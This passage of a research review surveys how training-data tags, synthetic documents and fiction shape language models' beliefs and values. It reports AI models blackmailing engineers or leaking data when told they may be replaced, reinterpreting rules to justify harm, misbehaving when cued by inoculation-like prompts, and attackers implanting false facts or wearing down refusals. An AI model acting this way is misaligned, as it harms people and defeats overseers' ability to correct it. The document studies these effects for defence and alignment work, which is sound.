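| 300 | down by a factor of 3 | no loss |
| 600 | down by a factor of 1.5 | not reported |
| 1,000 | down by a factor of 1.3 | not reported |

All the losses are relative to 100 exposures without junk, so at 100 exposures the marker made the model store about ten times as much useful knowledge. The model had no prior information about what the token meant. Putting a unique token on the junk also worked.

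Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that developers should put domain names in front of all pretraining documents, so that models can learn on their own which sites are rich in knowledge. That is plausible, but the junk in this experiment was worthless because its facts almost never recurred, not because they were false. Junk that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did no harm to the learning of useful facts. The marker helped the model identify biographies worth memorising because their facts would recur, and by that standard a rumour repeated on thousands of websites is also worth memorising.

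The benefit is also likely to be smaller on real web pages, since their facts don't divide neatly into ones that recur and ones that don't. In MeCo, adding domain names, whether real or scrambled, raised the benchmark average by only about a point.

### How far untagged falsehoods spread

Neither experiment shows that a mark makes a model reject a claim. To judge whether a warning does that, it helps to know how much false text affects a model without one. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. They trained matching models on true statements.

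A model can repeat a falsehood almost every time it is tested directly but act on it far less often. In direct tests, the models trained on false statements preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. The models also answered yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed program used their answers to pick the capital from eight cards. In this game, training on false statements raised the share of false capitals picked by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with training on true ones.

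A model could also answer correctly when asked directly and still make the wrong decision. With half as many false statements, the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one in 63 picks, and in 26 of those it still gave the country's true capital in the direct test.

A second experiment used real Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, and had charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. After training on the posts, 15 of a model's 36 answers included the claim that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183. When the team rewrote the posts with the correct count but kept the words "arrests for arson",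 58.3% of the model's answers still included the claim of arrests.

Training on the truth afterwards had mixed results. In one version of the capitals experiment, it restored the direct answers to at least 96.4% correct, but accuracy in the game was 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never trained on the falsehoods scored 88.4% after the same correction. Lingering belief in the false capitals probably doesn't explain the low game score, because the program picked them on only 25 of 825 boards. The model's yes-or-no answers had become almost random. This result comes from a single model and three runs. In another version, where false statements appeared beside the true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%.

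### Documents that announce they are false

Slocum and colleagues tested warnings directly. For each false claim, their usual corpus mixes 40,000 synthetic documents (about 20 million tokens) with the same number of ordinary web pages. The claims range from plausible ones, such as a golfer's refusal to join a rival tour, to egregious ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Without a warning, the model learned most of the plausible claims. It used them in indirectly related tasks and usually defended them in an argument.

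The team then opened each document with a notice. One described the text as "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data" to spread a falsehood. A longer one summarised the false account and pointed out which parts were wrong. A third called the text a fake from "Makebelievistan". All three weakened the models' belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the rest. When the team asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised the notice and identified the text as false, but training on the documents had still implanted the claims.

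Models can also fail to use a warning in a prompt. Guo and colleagues found that two small models moved further towards a hint when the stated reliability was 1% than when it was 5%.

One kind of instruction did work. The team finetuned the model on chats that began by stating that a set of facts was false and then telling the model to pretend it was true. When they removed this instruction for testing, the model no longer believed the claims. They suggest that the finetuning changed how the model played a role but not how it ordinarily answered. The approach was less effective with documents, where it completely prevented belief only in the egregious claims.

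The Jones Foods transcripts got into Claude Opus 4's training data without the instructions that set up the fiction. The evidence above suggests that labeling them "fiction" might have helped little, and that restoring the instructions might have helped more. But the comparison is rough, because the transcripts affected how the model presented itself as well as what it held to be true.

Slocum and colleagues' standard method also puts a fixed tag, which doesn't count towards the loss, in front of every synthetic document. The tag and the ordinary web pages together made the model much less likely to bring up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations, but the model still held the claim when asked about it. The tag therefore affected when the model produced that kind of text far more than whether it accepted the content.

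### A tag whose contents the model accepts

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to build a tag that a model would trust, so that they could test models under false beliefs without finetuning a new model for each one. They trained a model on many examples, each with a false statement in a "facts" tag followed by a document written as though the statement were true. As in metadata conditioning, only the document counted towards the loss. They also included some true statements so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

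They then put new false statements in the tag and questioned the eight-billion-parameter model. They counted an answer only if the model acted on the statement without citing the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate of such answers was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 different statements, and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Adding more statements raised the rate more than adding documents for each statement. In a smaller test with 40 statements, going from one document per statement to 500 raised the rate only from 0.21 to 0.32.

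The model accepted the statements less firmly than after finetuning on a single claim, and it backed down more often when a user pushed back. Sutradhar and Roger also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout of the model's internal activations. These words were frequent when the original model read a false statement in the tag, and rare after training. This is evidence against the model only pretending to accept the statements. However, the team tested models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and stronger ones may be harder to convince.

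A tag can apparently confine belief in false statements to contexts where the tag appears, but only if the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment in training, is low enough. At the lowest of three rates, belief in the false statements without the tag stayed at the level of the untrained model, but it rose at both higher rates.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the mark indicated in training | What using the mark helped to predict | Effect |
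|---|---|---|---|
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | whether a definition fitted later answers | answers in other documents | slightly more absorbed from the reliable tag |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | whether facts would recur | the same facts in later biographies | up to ten times as much absorbed |
| Slocum and colleagues, notices | that the document was false | nothing outside the document | little, except for egregious claims |
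| Sutradhar and Roger | what the document would assert | the document itself | most new statements accepted while in the tag |

The third column explains most of the pattern. In the first two experiments, treating marked text differently lowered the loss elsewhere in the corpus. Slocum and colleagues' notices were accurately worded, but using them didn't make any other document easier to predict. The model still had to predict the false text, and accepting the claim was one way to do that. An instruction to pretend provides another way, because it accounts for the false statements that follow. The statement in the facts tag summarises the next document, so using it immediately lowers the loss on that document.

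Familiar words alone seem to have a limited effect. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used "is" and "is not" as tags and skipped the first round. The model learned more from the "is" statements when tested on names, but not when tested on facts such as where the person had lived.

The number of documents may also explain why the notices appeared to do so little. Slocum and colleagues found that belief in the more plausible claims was already high after 10,000 documents, while belief in the egregious ones kept rising. If a notice halved the effect of each document, 40,000 documents could still fully implant a plausible claim, and the loss would be visible only for the egregious claims, which is the pattern the researchers observed. Repeating the test with 2,000 to 10,000 documents would show whether the notices have a modest effect that the larger number of documents hid.

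### Retraction notices and satire labels

None of these teams tested a real retraction notice or satire label, so the following is inference. Suppose the Courier reports that a contractor bribed two councillors over the bridge, then retracts the story with a notice at the top of the page. It also runs a piece labelled "Satire" in which the council replaces the bridge with a zip wire.

Slocum and colleagues' results imply that the labels will help most with implausible claims, which readers already tend to doubt. A notice is more likely to weaken a model's belief in the absurd zip-wire claim than in the plausible bribery claim. Labels should therefore help less with retracted stories and scientific papers, which are usually plausible enough to have been published.

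Allen-Zhu and Li's results are consistent with this. Other documents seldom repeat satirical claims as fact, so a consistent satire label could work like their marker on junk. But a dozen other sites may have copied the bribery story before the Courier retracted it, and those copies would make a model more likely to learn it. They probably wouldn't carry the retraction notice, and a copy of the Courier's own page crawled before the retraction wouldn't either.

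To work as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags did, a retraction notice would need to have standard wording and appear before the claims it withdraws. The training data would also need many other documents in which retracted claims turn out to be wrong. Publishers could standardize the wording and position. A developer could create the other documents by writing questions about thousands of retracted stories, with answers that don't rely on the retracted claims. Without those documents, a notice at the top of a page is mostly followed by the claims it withdraws, so the model learns to expect those claims after a notice.

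In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, false claims typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to take hold, so one local story on a single page would probably have little effect on the model, with or without a label. If the story spread, a direct question wouldn't be enough to test whether the model still relied on it. Tian and Rizoiu's results suggest that a model could correctly answer that the Courier had retracted the bribery story and still advise a neighbouring council against hiring the contractor.

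If the dataset's record still includes the notice, a developer can drop the retracted page or train on a corrected version that doesn't repeat the accusation, instead of relying on the notice to change what the model learns.

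## Can tags from training control how a model behaves in use?

In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, a fixed tag affected when a model brought up a false claim far more than whether it held the claim. A tag like that is a poor tool for correcting beliefs, but it may be a good one for choosing what a model writes. Conditional inference means putting a source tag in front of a prompt when the model is in use. A model trained with web addresses might get this prompt:

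```
URL: www.millbrookcourier.example

The council voted to
```

Given the same four words, the model should continue in the style of a local newspaper if a newspaper's address is at the top, and write a forum post if the address is a forum's.

### Real and invented addresses

Gao and colleagues tested conditional inference on MeCo and found that the model still responded to tags after its cooldown on untagged text, which could have erased that response. They had 1.6-billion-parameter models write 4,096 short passages from scratch, with and without `en.wikipedia.org` in front, and rated the passages with Detoxify, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be abusive. The address made both the standard model's and MeCo's passages less toxic, and it had a larger effect on MeCo's.

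The standard model had never trained on tags, but it could still have learned to associate Wikipedia's address with encyclopaedic prose, because ordinary web pages often mention the address. The test was also easy, since encyclopaedias rarely contain insults and nothing in the prompt encouraged them. The result therefore doesn't show whether the address would restrain a model that a user was provoking.

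An address can also change how well a model answers questions. The table gives MeCo's scores with no solved examples in the prompt. Fact Monster is a trivia site, and 4chan is an anonymous message board known for offensive posts.

| Address in the prompt | Common sense | Elementary science | School science, easier | School science, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 48.4 | 69.6 | 43.2 |
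| 4chan | 53.6 | 47.8 | 66.7 | 41.1 |
| Fact Monster | 60.9 | 52.4 | 70.7 | 45.7 |

On the common-sense questions, the model scored 7.3 points higher with the trivia site's address than with 4chan's. Most of that gap came from the trivia site's address raising the score, since 4chan's lowered it by only 1.1 points. The table has no figures for a model trained without tags, so it can't show how much of the effect depends on tagged training.

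Gao and colleagues made that comparison using invented addresses. They wrote a suitable one for each of their ten benchmarks, such as `www.factquizmaster.com`, without trying several and keeping the best. With five solved examples in the prompt, the addresses raised the standard model's average score from 55.7 to 55.8 and MeCo's from 56.7 to 57.2. Half a point from one model is weak evidence, but it suggests that MeCo had learned to use the words inside an address. Scrambled addresses sped up training as much as real ones did, but a model trained on them couldn't interpret a new address, because the string would carry no meaning.

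### Amplifying a tag

If a tag pushes the model's predictions in a useful direction, a developer can push them further the same way. This is called guidance. At each step, the model computes a raw score (a logit) for every possible next token, once with the tag and once without. The program then combines the two:

guided score = untagged score + γ · (tagged score − untagged score)

With γ = 0 the tag has no effect, and γ = 1 is ordinary conditional inference. Above 1, the program exaggerates whatever difference the tag made. In terms of probabilities, the formula becomes

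p(guided) ∝ p(next | text) · [p(next | tag, text) / p(next | text)]^γ

where ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1.

In May 2025, Fan and colleagues tried using tags from training to control how a model behaves in use. One of their prompts began "Common causes of balance problems in older people include". As an example with invented numbers, suppose that "medication" and "falls" each have a 0.10 probability of coming next without a tag, and that a health tag doubles the first probability and halves the second.

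| γ | "medication" | "falls" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 4 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.283 | 0.035 | 8 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.025 | 16 to 1 |

(The probabilities are before rescaling, which doesn't change the ratios.)

The team had models complete 50 health prompts and 50 history prompts, and asked GPT-4o to score the results from 1 to 10 for qualities such as correctness and relevance. On the health prompts, a model trained with topic and format tags scored 8.01 without a tag, 8.26 with one, and 9.07 with guidance, which exaggerates the tag's effect, at γ = 1.5. The standard model, which had never trained on tags, scored 7.75, 7.79 and 7.66, so guidance didn't help it. Across two subjects and three types of tag, the tag-trained model with guidance outscored the standard model with guidance in five of six comparisons. The exception was a quality-score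 tag on the history prompts, where the standard model scored 7.04 and the tag-trained model 6.45.

Topic and format tags gave the largest improvements under guidance, even though they had not sped up training. Whether a tag speeds up training is therefore a poor guide to how well it can steer the model.

Guidance can also make a model write nonsense. Fan and colleagues gave a model a tag for a personal blog about fashion and beauty and had it complete "Julius Caesar was assassinated because". The reason it gave was his attempt to become king at γ = 0, his taste in makeup at γ = 2, and too much jewellery at γ = 4. The tag controlled what kind of text the model wrote, but the text became less factual as γ increased.

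### Marking conduct instead of source

A text's source is only a rough guide to the conduct the text contains, since Wikipedia quotes insults and some 4chan threads are polite. A developer who cares about conduct can tag text for it directly.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score every sentence in the corpus for toxicity, then put one special token before each good sentence and another before each bad one. The model trained on all of the text, including the bad sentences. In use, it was prompted with the good token.

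The models had only 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Their writing had an average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.0141 after standard training and 0.0011 after training with the marks. Because the same classifier labelled the corpus and scored the results, some of the improvement may be specific to what that classifier detects. Korbak and colleagues got the same kind of improvement when they marked sentences containing personal information and lines of Python code that broke style rules. Marking single sentences or lines worked much better than marking whole documents.

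An alternative to tagging is to filter out the bad documents. For a fair comparison, Korbak and colleagues repeated the remaining documents until the model had trained on the same number of tokens. Filtering did well against tagging and beat it on Python style. But on Python style and personal information, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method they tried, measured by how far the model's predictions differed from those of a much larger model.

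The score for leaked personal information was also lower when the marks were introduced earlier in training. It was 0.0013 with marks throughout, 0.0018 with marks in only the second half, and 0.0023 with marks in only the last tenth.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) marked only harmful text and steered the model away from that mark, instead of towards a mark for good text. In passages that a classifier rated unsafe, the researchers inserted a warning token at random positions, making up 5% of the passage. In use, the program keeps several candidate continuations at each step and detects harm by checking how likely the model is to produce the warning token after each one. It discards the half where the warning token is most likely and continues with the most likely of the remaining candidates.

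The team tested 1.7-billion-parameter models on harmful requests. After ordinary safety finetuning, every version almost always refused, so the team finetuned them further on harmless school maths problems, which often weakens refusals, and tested them again.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus unsafe text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
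| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education texts | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tokens | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly easier to misuse. Korbak and colleagues mostly measured what a model wrote unprompted, which may explain why their result seems inconsistent with this one. A model trained on little abusive text will rarely produce it unprompted, but it may also have learned less about recognising harmful requests.

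When Maini and colleagues used warning tokens only in finetuning, about 30% of requests succeeded, compared with 8.4% when the tokens were used in pretraining. They conclude that the tokens belong in pretraining. That may be right, but they describe the finetuning-only model's pretraining as standard, which suggests that it also lacked the rewritten texts, refusals and moral education. If so, the tokens lowered the success rate by about 9 points in finetuning (from 38.8% to 30%) and by 11.6 points in pretraining (from 20.0% to 8.4%). The reduction is still larger in pretraining, but the difference is much smaller than the gap between 30% and 8.4%.

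### Forged tags and imitated sources

A tag in the prompt is text, so anyone who can write part of the prompt can add one. If a developer puts Wikipedia's address at the top, a user can type 4chan's address underneath. A fraudster could put the Courier's address in front of an invented story.

A user can steer the model without a tag. In the mixture formula for untagged text, the model estimates p(source | text) from the words so far. *Steerable by Design* points out that whoever writes the context controls this estimate. A few sentences in the style of a forum can be enough to shift the model towards that style.

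Korbak and colleagues tested their good mark against hostile prompts. For ten rounds, they had another language model write prompts intended to provoke bad text, keep the most successful, and write more like them. The models trained with marks remained much harder to provoke than standard ones, by up to a factor of ten. But the prompts grew more effective over the rounds, with no clear sign of levelling off by the tenth.

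Special tokens are harder to forge than web addresses, because the company running the model can prevent users from entering them. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, tested what happens when a user enters one anyway. They put a token in front of hazardous sentences in a biology corpus and continued training the model on it. They then finetuned the model on hazardous questions with and without the token, training it to give the real answer when the token was present and refuse when it was absent. In normal use nobody supplies the token, so the model should refuse.

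Their 14-billion-parameter model refused 86.3% of hazardous questions. When the team put the token in the question, the rate rose to 88.8%. When the software split the typed token into ordinary characters, as it would if the company left the token out of its public vocabulary, the rate was 97.3%. The forgery therefore failed, possibly because the token was in the question. In finetuning, it came directly before the answer, where chatbot users normally can't write. Someone with a copy of the model could put it there, but Lee and colleagues exclude such attackers from their claims.

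Their method also made refusals more selective. A model finetuned on refusals alone refused 97 of 166 harmless virology questions, while the model that had also learned the hazardous answers refused 33.

### A control input that the prompt can't write to

*Steerable by Design* removes the tags from the text. Its three-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, has two parts. The decoder reads the text so far and writes the next token, as in an ordinary language model. The encoder reads a list of features that describe the upcoming text. The decoder can use the encoder's output but can't change it. A user's words go only to the decoder, so typing the name of a feature doesn't set it.

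The team wanted a broad set of controls, because with only a few they would have to retrain the model whenever someone needed another. They started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into many features, some of which match recognisable concepts. Theirs had 65,536 features from Google's Gemma 3 4B. They dropped features that were too rare, too common or hard to interpret, which left 16,261. After merging near-synonyms and grouping related features, they selected 844 units, each described in ordinary words.

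They then cut the training documents into short segments and recorded which units were active in each one. During training, the encoder received some of the active units and some of the inactive ones, which were marked as absent. They also spliced segments together so that the preceding text was less useful for predicting what came next. This made the features more useful for lowering the loss, so the model learned to rely on them. The model also learned to predict the next segment's features, so it can supply its own when nobody sets them. An operator steers the model by blending those predictions with the features of a chosen concept, which can come from labelled examples or a one-sentence description.

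The robustness tests covered 50 concepts. In each test, an attacker added text to the user's instruction to keep the concept out of the reply without spoiling the reply. The first attacker in the table is a language model that proposed and revised its wording up to eight times. The second trained on each concept for 40 steps. The Pythia models are ordinary models of similar size that the team finetuned to follow a concept given in the prompt.

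| Model and control | Concept score kept, revised wording | Concepts removed, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, features from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Mancelle-3B, features from a description | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| Pythia, instruction in the prompt | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia, list of features in the prompt | 73% | 11 of 33 |

Finetuning an ordinary model worked nearly as well as a separate input against the weaker attacker, and the large difference appeared only against the trained attacker. Models given only an instruction in the prompt, with no special finetuning, did far worse, keeping 19% to 26% of their scores against the weaker attacker.

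The team also tried an attacker that could add optimised vectors to the prompt, which needn't correspond to real words. Mancelle-3B kept 81% of its concept score, and the Pythia models kept 33% to 42%. The best evidence that the separate input accounts for the difference is a comparison at 400 million parameters between two models of almost the same size, trained on the same data with the same recipe. On a scale from 0 to 2, the model with the separate input scored 1.25 to 1.50 after the attacks, and the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

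The protection covers only the text input. An attacker who could write directly into the model's internals removed most of the steering. Text could also provide an indirect route, because the model predicts its own features from what it has read. The team expects that exploiting this would require access to the model's internals, but didn't report a test. The attack tests measured whether a concept stayed in a reply, which is easier to define than whether a model stays honest or refuses a dangerous request.

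The method takes a lot of compute. Labelling used 5% to 10% of the compute budget, and the share was that low only because the team labelled 54 billion tokens and trained on them nearly ten times. Labelling enough text to avoid repetition would take about half as much compute as pretraining. Mancelle-3B also scored 35.0% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 38.6% for the finetuned Pythia. The team attributes the lower score to the repeated data. If so, a developer could avoid it by labelling more text, but would need the extra compute to do so.

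### When the condition returns

Training a model on text tagged as good or bad doesn't remove the bad behaviour. Korbak and colleagues' model lowered its loss by learning to write toxic sentences after the bad token. Lee and colleagues' model still gave hazardous answers when the token was in the trained position. They regard this as an advantage because, across 24 training runs, models that retained more of the hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing only the hazardous questions. The risk is that something other than the intended tag will bring the behaviour back.

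Inoculation prompting makes the same trade in finetuning. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these normally learns both habits. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out in testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

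The proposed explanation is similar to one for the effect of a source tag. The instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training does less to change how the model writes in general. Nothing in the instruction accounts for the capitals, so the model learns to use them as a general habit.

The more serious use is to reduce emergent misalignment, in which a model finetuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated the wider misbehaviour, though the model still learned to write insecure code.

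The prompt's wording matters here, unlike in the scrambled-address experiment. A meaningless trigger string didn't work, and neither did a coding instruction that didn't mention the flaw. Finetuning is short, so the prompt has to elicit the behaviour from the start. A parallel paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that prompts worked better the more strongly they elicited the bad behaviour before training. Eliciting it can be difficult if the model already refuses such requests. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the prompts often failed to elicit the unwanted behaviour at all.

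However, a string can acquire the necessary meaning through earlier training. Tan and colleagues first trained a smaller model to associate "You are Bob" with Spanish, and the sentence then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A matching sentence about Alice, associated with capital letters, worked less well.

Tan and colleagues also found that the inoculated behaviour was easy to bring back. Their insecure-code model misbehaved under the instruction "You write insecure code" and, more surprisingly, under "You write secure code". The misbehaviour apparently depended on the instruction's general form rather than its meaning.

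*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on three datasets. Inoculated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even when the new prompt was harmless or meant the opposite. Training on answers that came from the model itself or included reasoning reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. This matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models.

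The same team found that the format of training data can act as a tag even when nobody intended it to. They finetuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model misbehaved in fewer than 0.4% of answers to standard test questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rate on these Python-string prompts was already 22.3%. Good behaviour on ordinary prompts therefore can't establish that the misbehaviour is gone. Dubiński and colleagues still think inoculation and mixing may be worthwhile, since both also reduced misbehaviour when the cue was present.

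Two later methods are meant to keep the condition narrow. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) leaves the inoculation prompt off a set of clean examples, so that the model also learns how to behave without it. The paper reports that this narrows the range of prompts that bring back the unwanted behaviour. One version uses a password as the condition and also trains the model to behave well when given a wrong password. *Inoculation Adapters* replaces the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted behaviour. A user can't type an adapter into a prompt, and the paper reports fewer unexpected triggers than with inoculation prompts.

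## What follows for shaping a model's values through training data?

Most methods for controlling a model's behavior with tags require a developer to mark the training data. Ordinary untagged documents can also change how a model behaves, which matters to anyone who writes for the web and has no say in how a company trains its models.

### What models learn from text about AI

Training corpora contain a lot of text about AI, from film plots in which a computer turns on its makers to research papers on how real systems might deceive people. Developers tell a chatbot that it is an AI assistant, so it may use this text about AI to predict what an AI assistant would do. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying the amount and kind of text about AI.

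They measured behavior with 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either build in the goals its developers specified or secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action.

Most of the questions came from articles and podcasts about AI safety. For each of these questions, language models wrote thousands of documents, including news reports, papers and science fiction, in which an AI in a similar situation behaved well or badly. The team added either the documents showing good behavior or those showing bad behavior to the corpus, where they made up about 1% of the tokens. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

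| Text about AI in the corpus | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |

The documents about well-behaved AI cut the score from 45% to 9% and did about as well on the textbook questions. All the models then received the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. This reduced the gap between the first and last rows from about 36 percentage points to 22.

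The documents about badly behaved AI raised the score a little at first, but after post-training, the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has seen often. Yet when they added such documents only in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that uses higher-quality data, the score after post-training was 44.6%, about ten points worse than with ordinary text. Nobody has a good explanation for why the timing reverses the effect.

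I would not expect a 22-point benefit in a modern chatbot. Picking one of two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task, and the team trained each model only once. They also tested OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, open models of about the same size with their own training recipes, which scored 17.3% and 15.2%, close to the 13.2% for the model trained with the added documents. Adding the documents also lowered average scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

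### Objections to filtering and to good examples

Removing text about AI that behaves badly, as the table might suggest doing, could leave a model without the context to recognise bad conduct, according to critics in online discussions of the research. Training data and scoring are always imperfect, and a model that understands how they can go wrong has a better chance of learning what its developers meant. Filtering could also make a model poor at advising on AI risk and helping with safety research.

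Tice and colleagues' results support the critics. Filtering lowered the score after post-training by only four points. The researchers' documents about well-behaved AI often describe the bad option and explain why the AI turned it down, so a model trained on them still learns about bad conduct. Maini and colleagues found that filtering alone made a model slightly easier to misuse, which also supports the critics.

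Another objection is that good examples may not teach the values they seem to show. A story in which an AI behaves well fits both an AI that means well and one that is waiting for a better moment to misbehave. One reply is to set stories many years after the AI's release, when it has had plenty of unwatched chances to misbehave and taken none. Such stories would be evidence against an AI that schemes impatiently, but much weaker evidence against one that acts only when it is certain nobody is testing it.

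Variengien (2026), in *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, worries that the method works for moderately capable models but fails for models that understand their own situation well. Such a model might work out that its makers had planted the examples and come to mistrust them. Variengien calls this speculative, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models are too weak to test it.

### How an explanation changes what a model learns

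A document can also explain why some conduct is good. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such explanations in *Model Spec Midtraining*, a project at the AI company Anthropic. They first trained models on synthetic documents discussing a model specification, which is a developer's description of how its model should behave, and then on examples of the behaviour.

In their simplest experiment, the team trained models on stated cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have that preference because cream cheese is cheap, because it is American, or for no further reason. The team wrote one specification that explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things and another that explained them by a liking for American things. They trained a separate copy of an eight-billion-parameter model on documents about each specification, then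 finetuned both copies on identical cheese conversations.

The copies learned different values from the same cheese conversations. The first came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both effects were weaker in models trained on the documents but not the conversations.

Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of why:

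odds after = odds before · p(cheese choices | affordability) / p(cheese choices | America)

If both values predict the cheese choices equally well, the fraction is 1 and the choices leave the odds unchanged. A model that the documents have already tilted towards affordability, at nine to one, say, will stay at nine to one. The conversations show that some value matters, and the documents determine which. (A model doesn't carry out this calculation, so the formula is only an analogy.)

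The same method worked on more serious behaviour. In one set of tests, a model running a company's email receives information that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. Training on documents about a specification, then finetuning on simple conversations, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one 32-billion-parameter model and from 54% to 7% in another. Finetuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. But with far more conversations, the second model's rate fell close to zero without the documents.

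Explaining the rules also made them harder to misuse. When the specification contained five bare rules, one model reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions at a rate of 20%. Adding more detailed rules reduced the rate to 12%, and adding the reasons for the rules reduced it to 2%.

Anthropic has also tried training on fiction. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why earlier Claude models had blackmailed engineers in a test scenario. They think Claude continued the scenario as if it were the opening of a dramatic story, acting as AIs do in science fiction. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's name for its specification) and on clearly fictional stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from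 scores on its own answers.

Tice and colleagues tried rewriting classic novels to include a steadfast AI companion, but this worked far less well than their documents about specific dilemmas. They suspect that too many of the tokens were plot and scenery, and that small models can't generalise from gentle fiction to high-stakes choices. Their results are compatible with Anthropic's, because Anthropic's stories often narrated the character's reasons and its models are probably much larger.

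### Who can do what

These experiments were all run by people who controlled the training. Others have fewer means:

| Means | Publisher | Dataset builder | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | writes the text | can rewrite it | can commission new text |
| Volume | own output and reprints | can add or repeat documents | can also choose when the model trains on them |
| Licence and quality metadata | attaches it | keeps, corrects or computes it | decides whether to use it |
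| Filtering | can only opt out | yes | yes |
| Tagging | visible notices only | can store fields for later tags | yes |
| Reweighting | no | yes | yes, at each stage |

### A publisher outside the laboratory

Publishers can best shape a model's values through the wording of the main text, because extractors try to keep that text. *Story Imprinting* (2026) gives some idea of which wording matters. It finetuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser was insulted and then slipped harmful advice into friendly answers. The finetuned model did the same in 16% of test conversations when the user became rude, and never when the user stayed polite.

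Another experiment mixed stories about helpful characters, who shared one odd habit, with stories about dismissive characters, who shared a different one. The model showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. A publisher who wants to set a good example should therefore give the good conduct to a character who, like a chatbot, is polite, knowledgeable and willing to help. For the same reason, an obviously nasty villain may do less harm than a charming one.

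The main obstacle for a publisher is volume. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens. If the Courier published 10,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each, that would be 10 million tokens, or 0.002% of their full corpus. Anthropic got a clear improvement from only 14 million tokens of stories, but it trained on them in a separate stage after pretraining, which a publisher can't arrange. Reprints add less than they seem to because deduplication removes most exact copies.

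An open licence lets more dataset builders include the text, though there is no evidence that the licence itself affects a model's values. Opting out would have almost no effect on those values, because even removing most text about AI from the corpus had a small effect after post-training.

A publisher could also offer its text directly to researchers. A group called Hyperstition curated hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI, and Tice and colleagues used some in their experiments. Offering text directly avoids the extractor and lets the publisher discuss how a developer will use the text.

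### A dataset builder

A builder can filter out bad examples, but the case for doing so is weak. Tice and colleagues' filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, most of it presumably harmless. When they added the good documents, the score after post-training was 15.6% with a filtered corpus and 13.2% with an unfiltered one. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the scores were 7.3% with filtering and 9.3% without. Filtering therefore made no consistent difference once the good documents were added.

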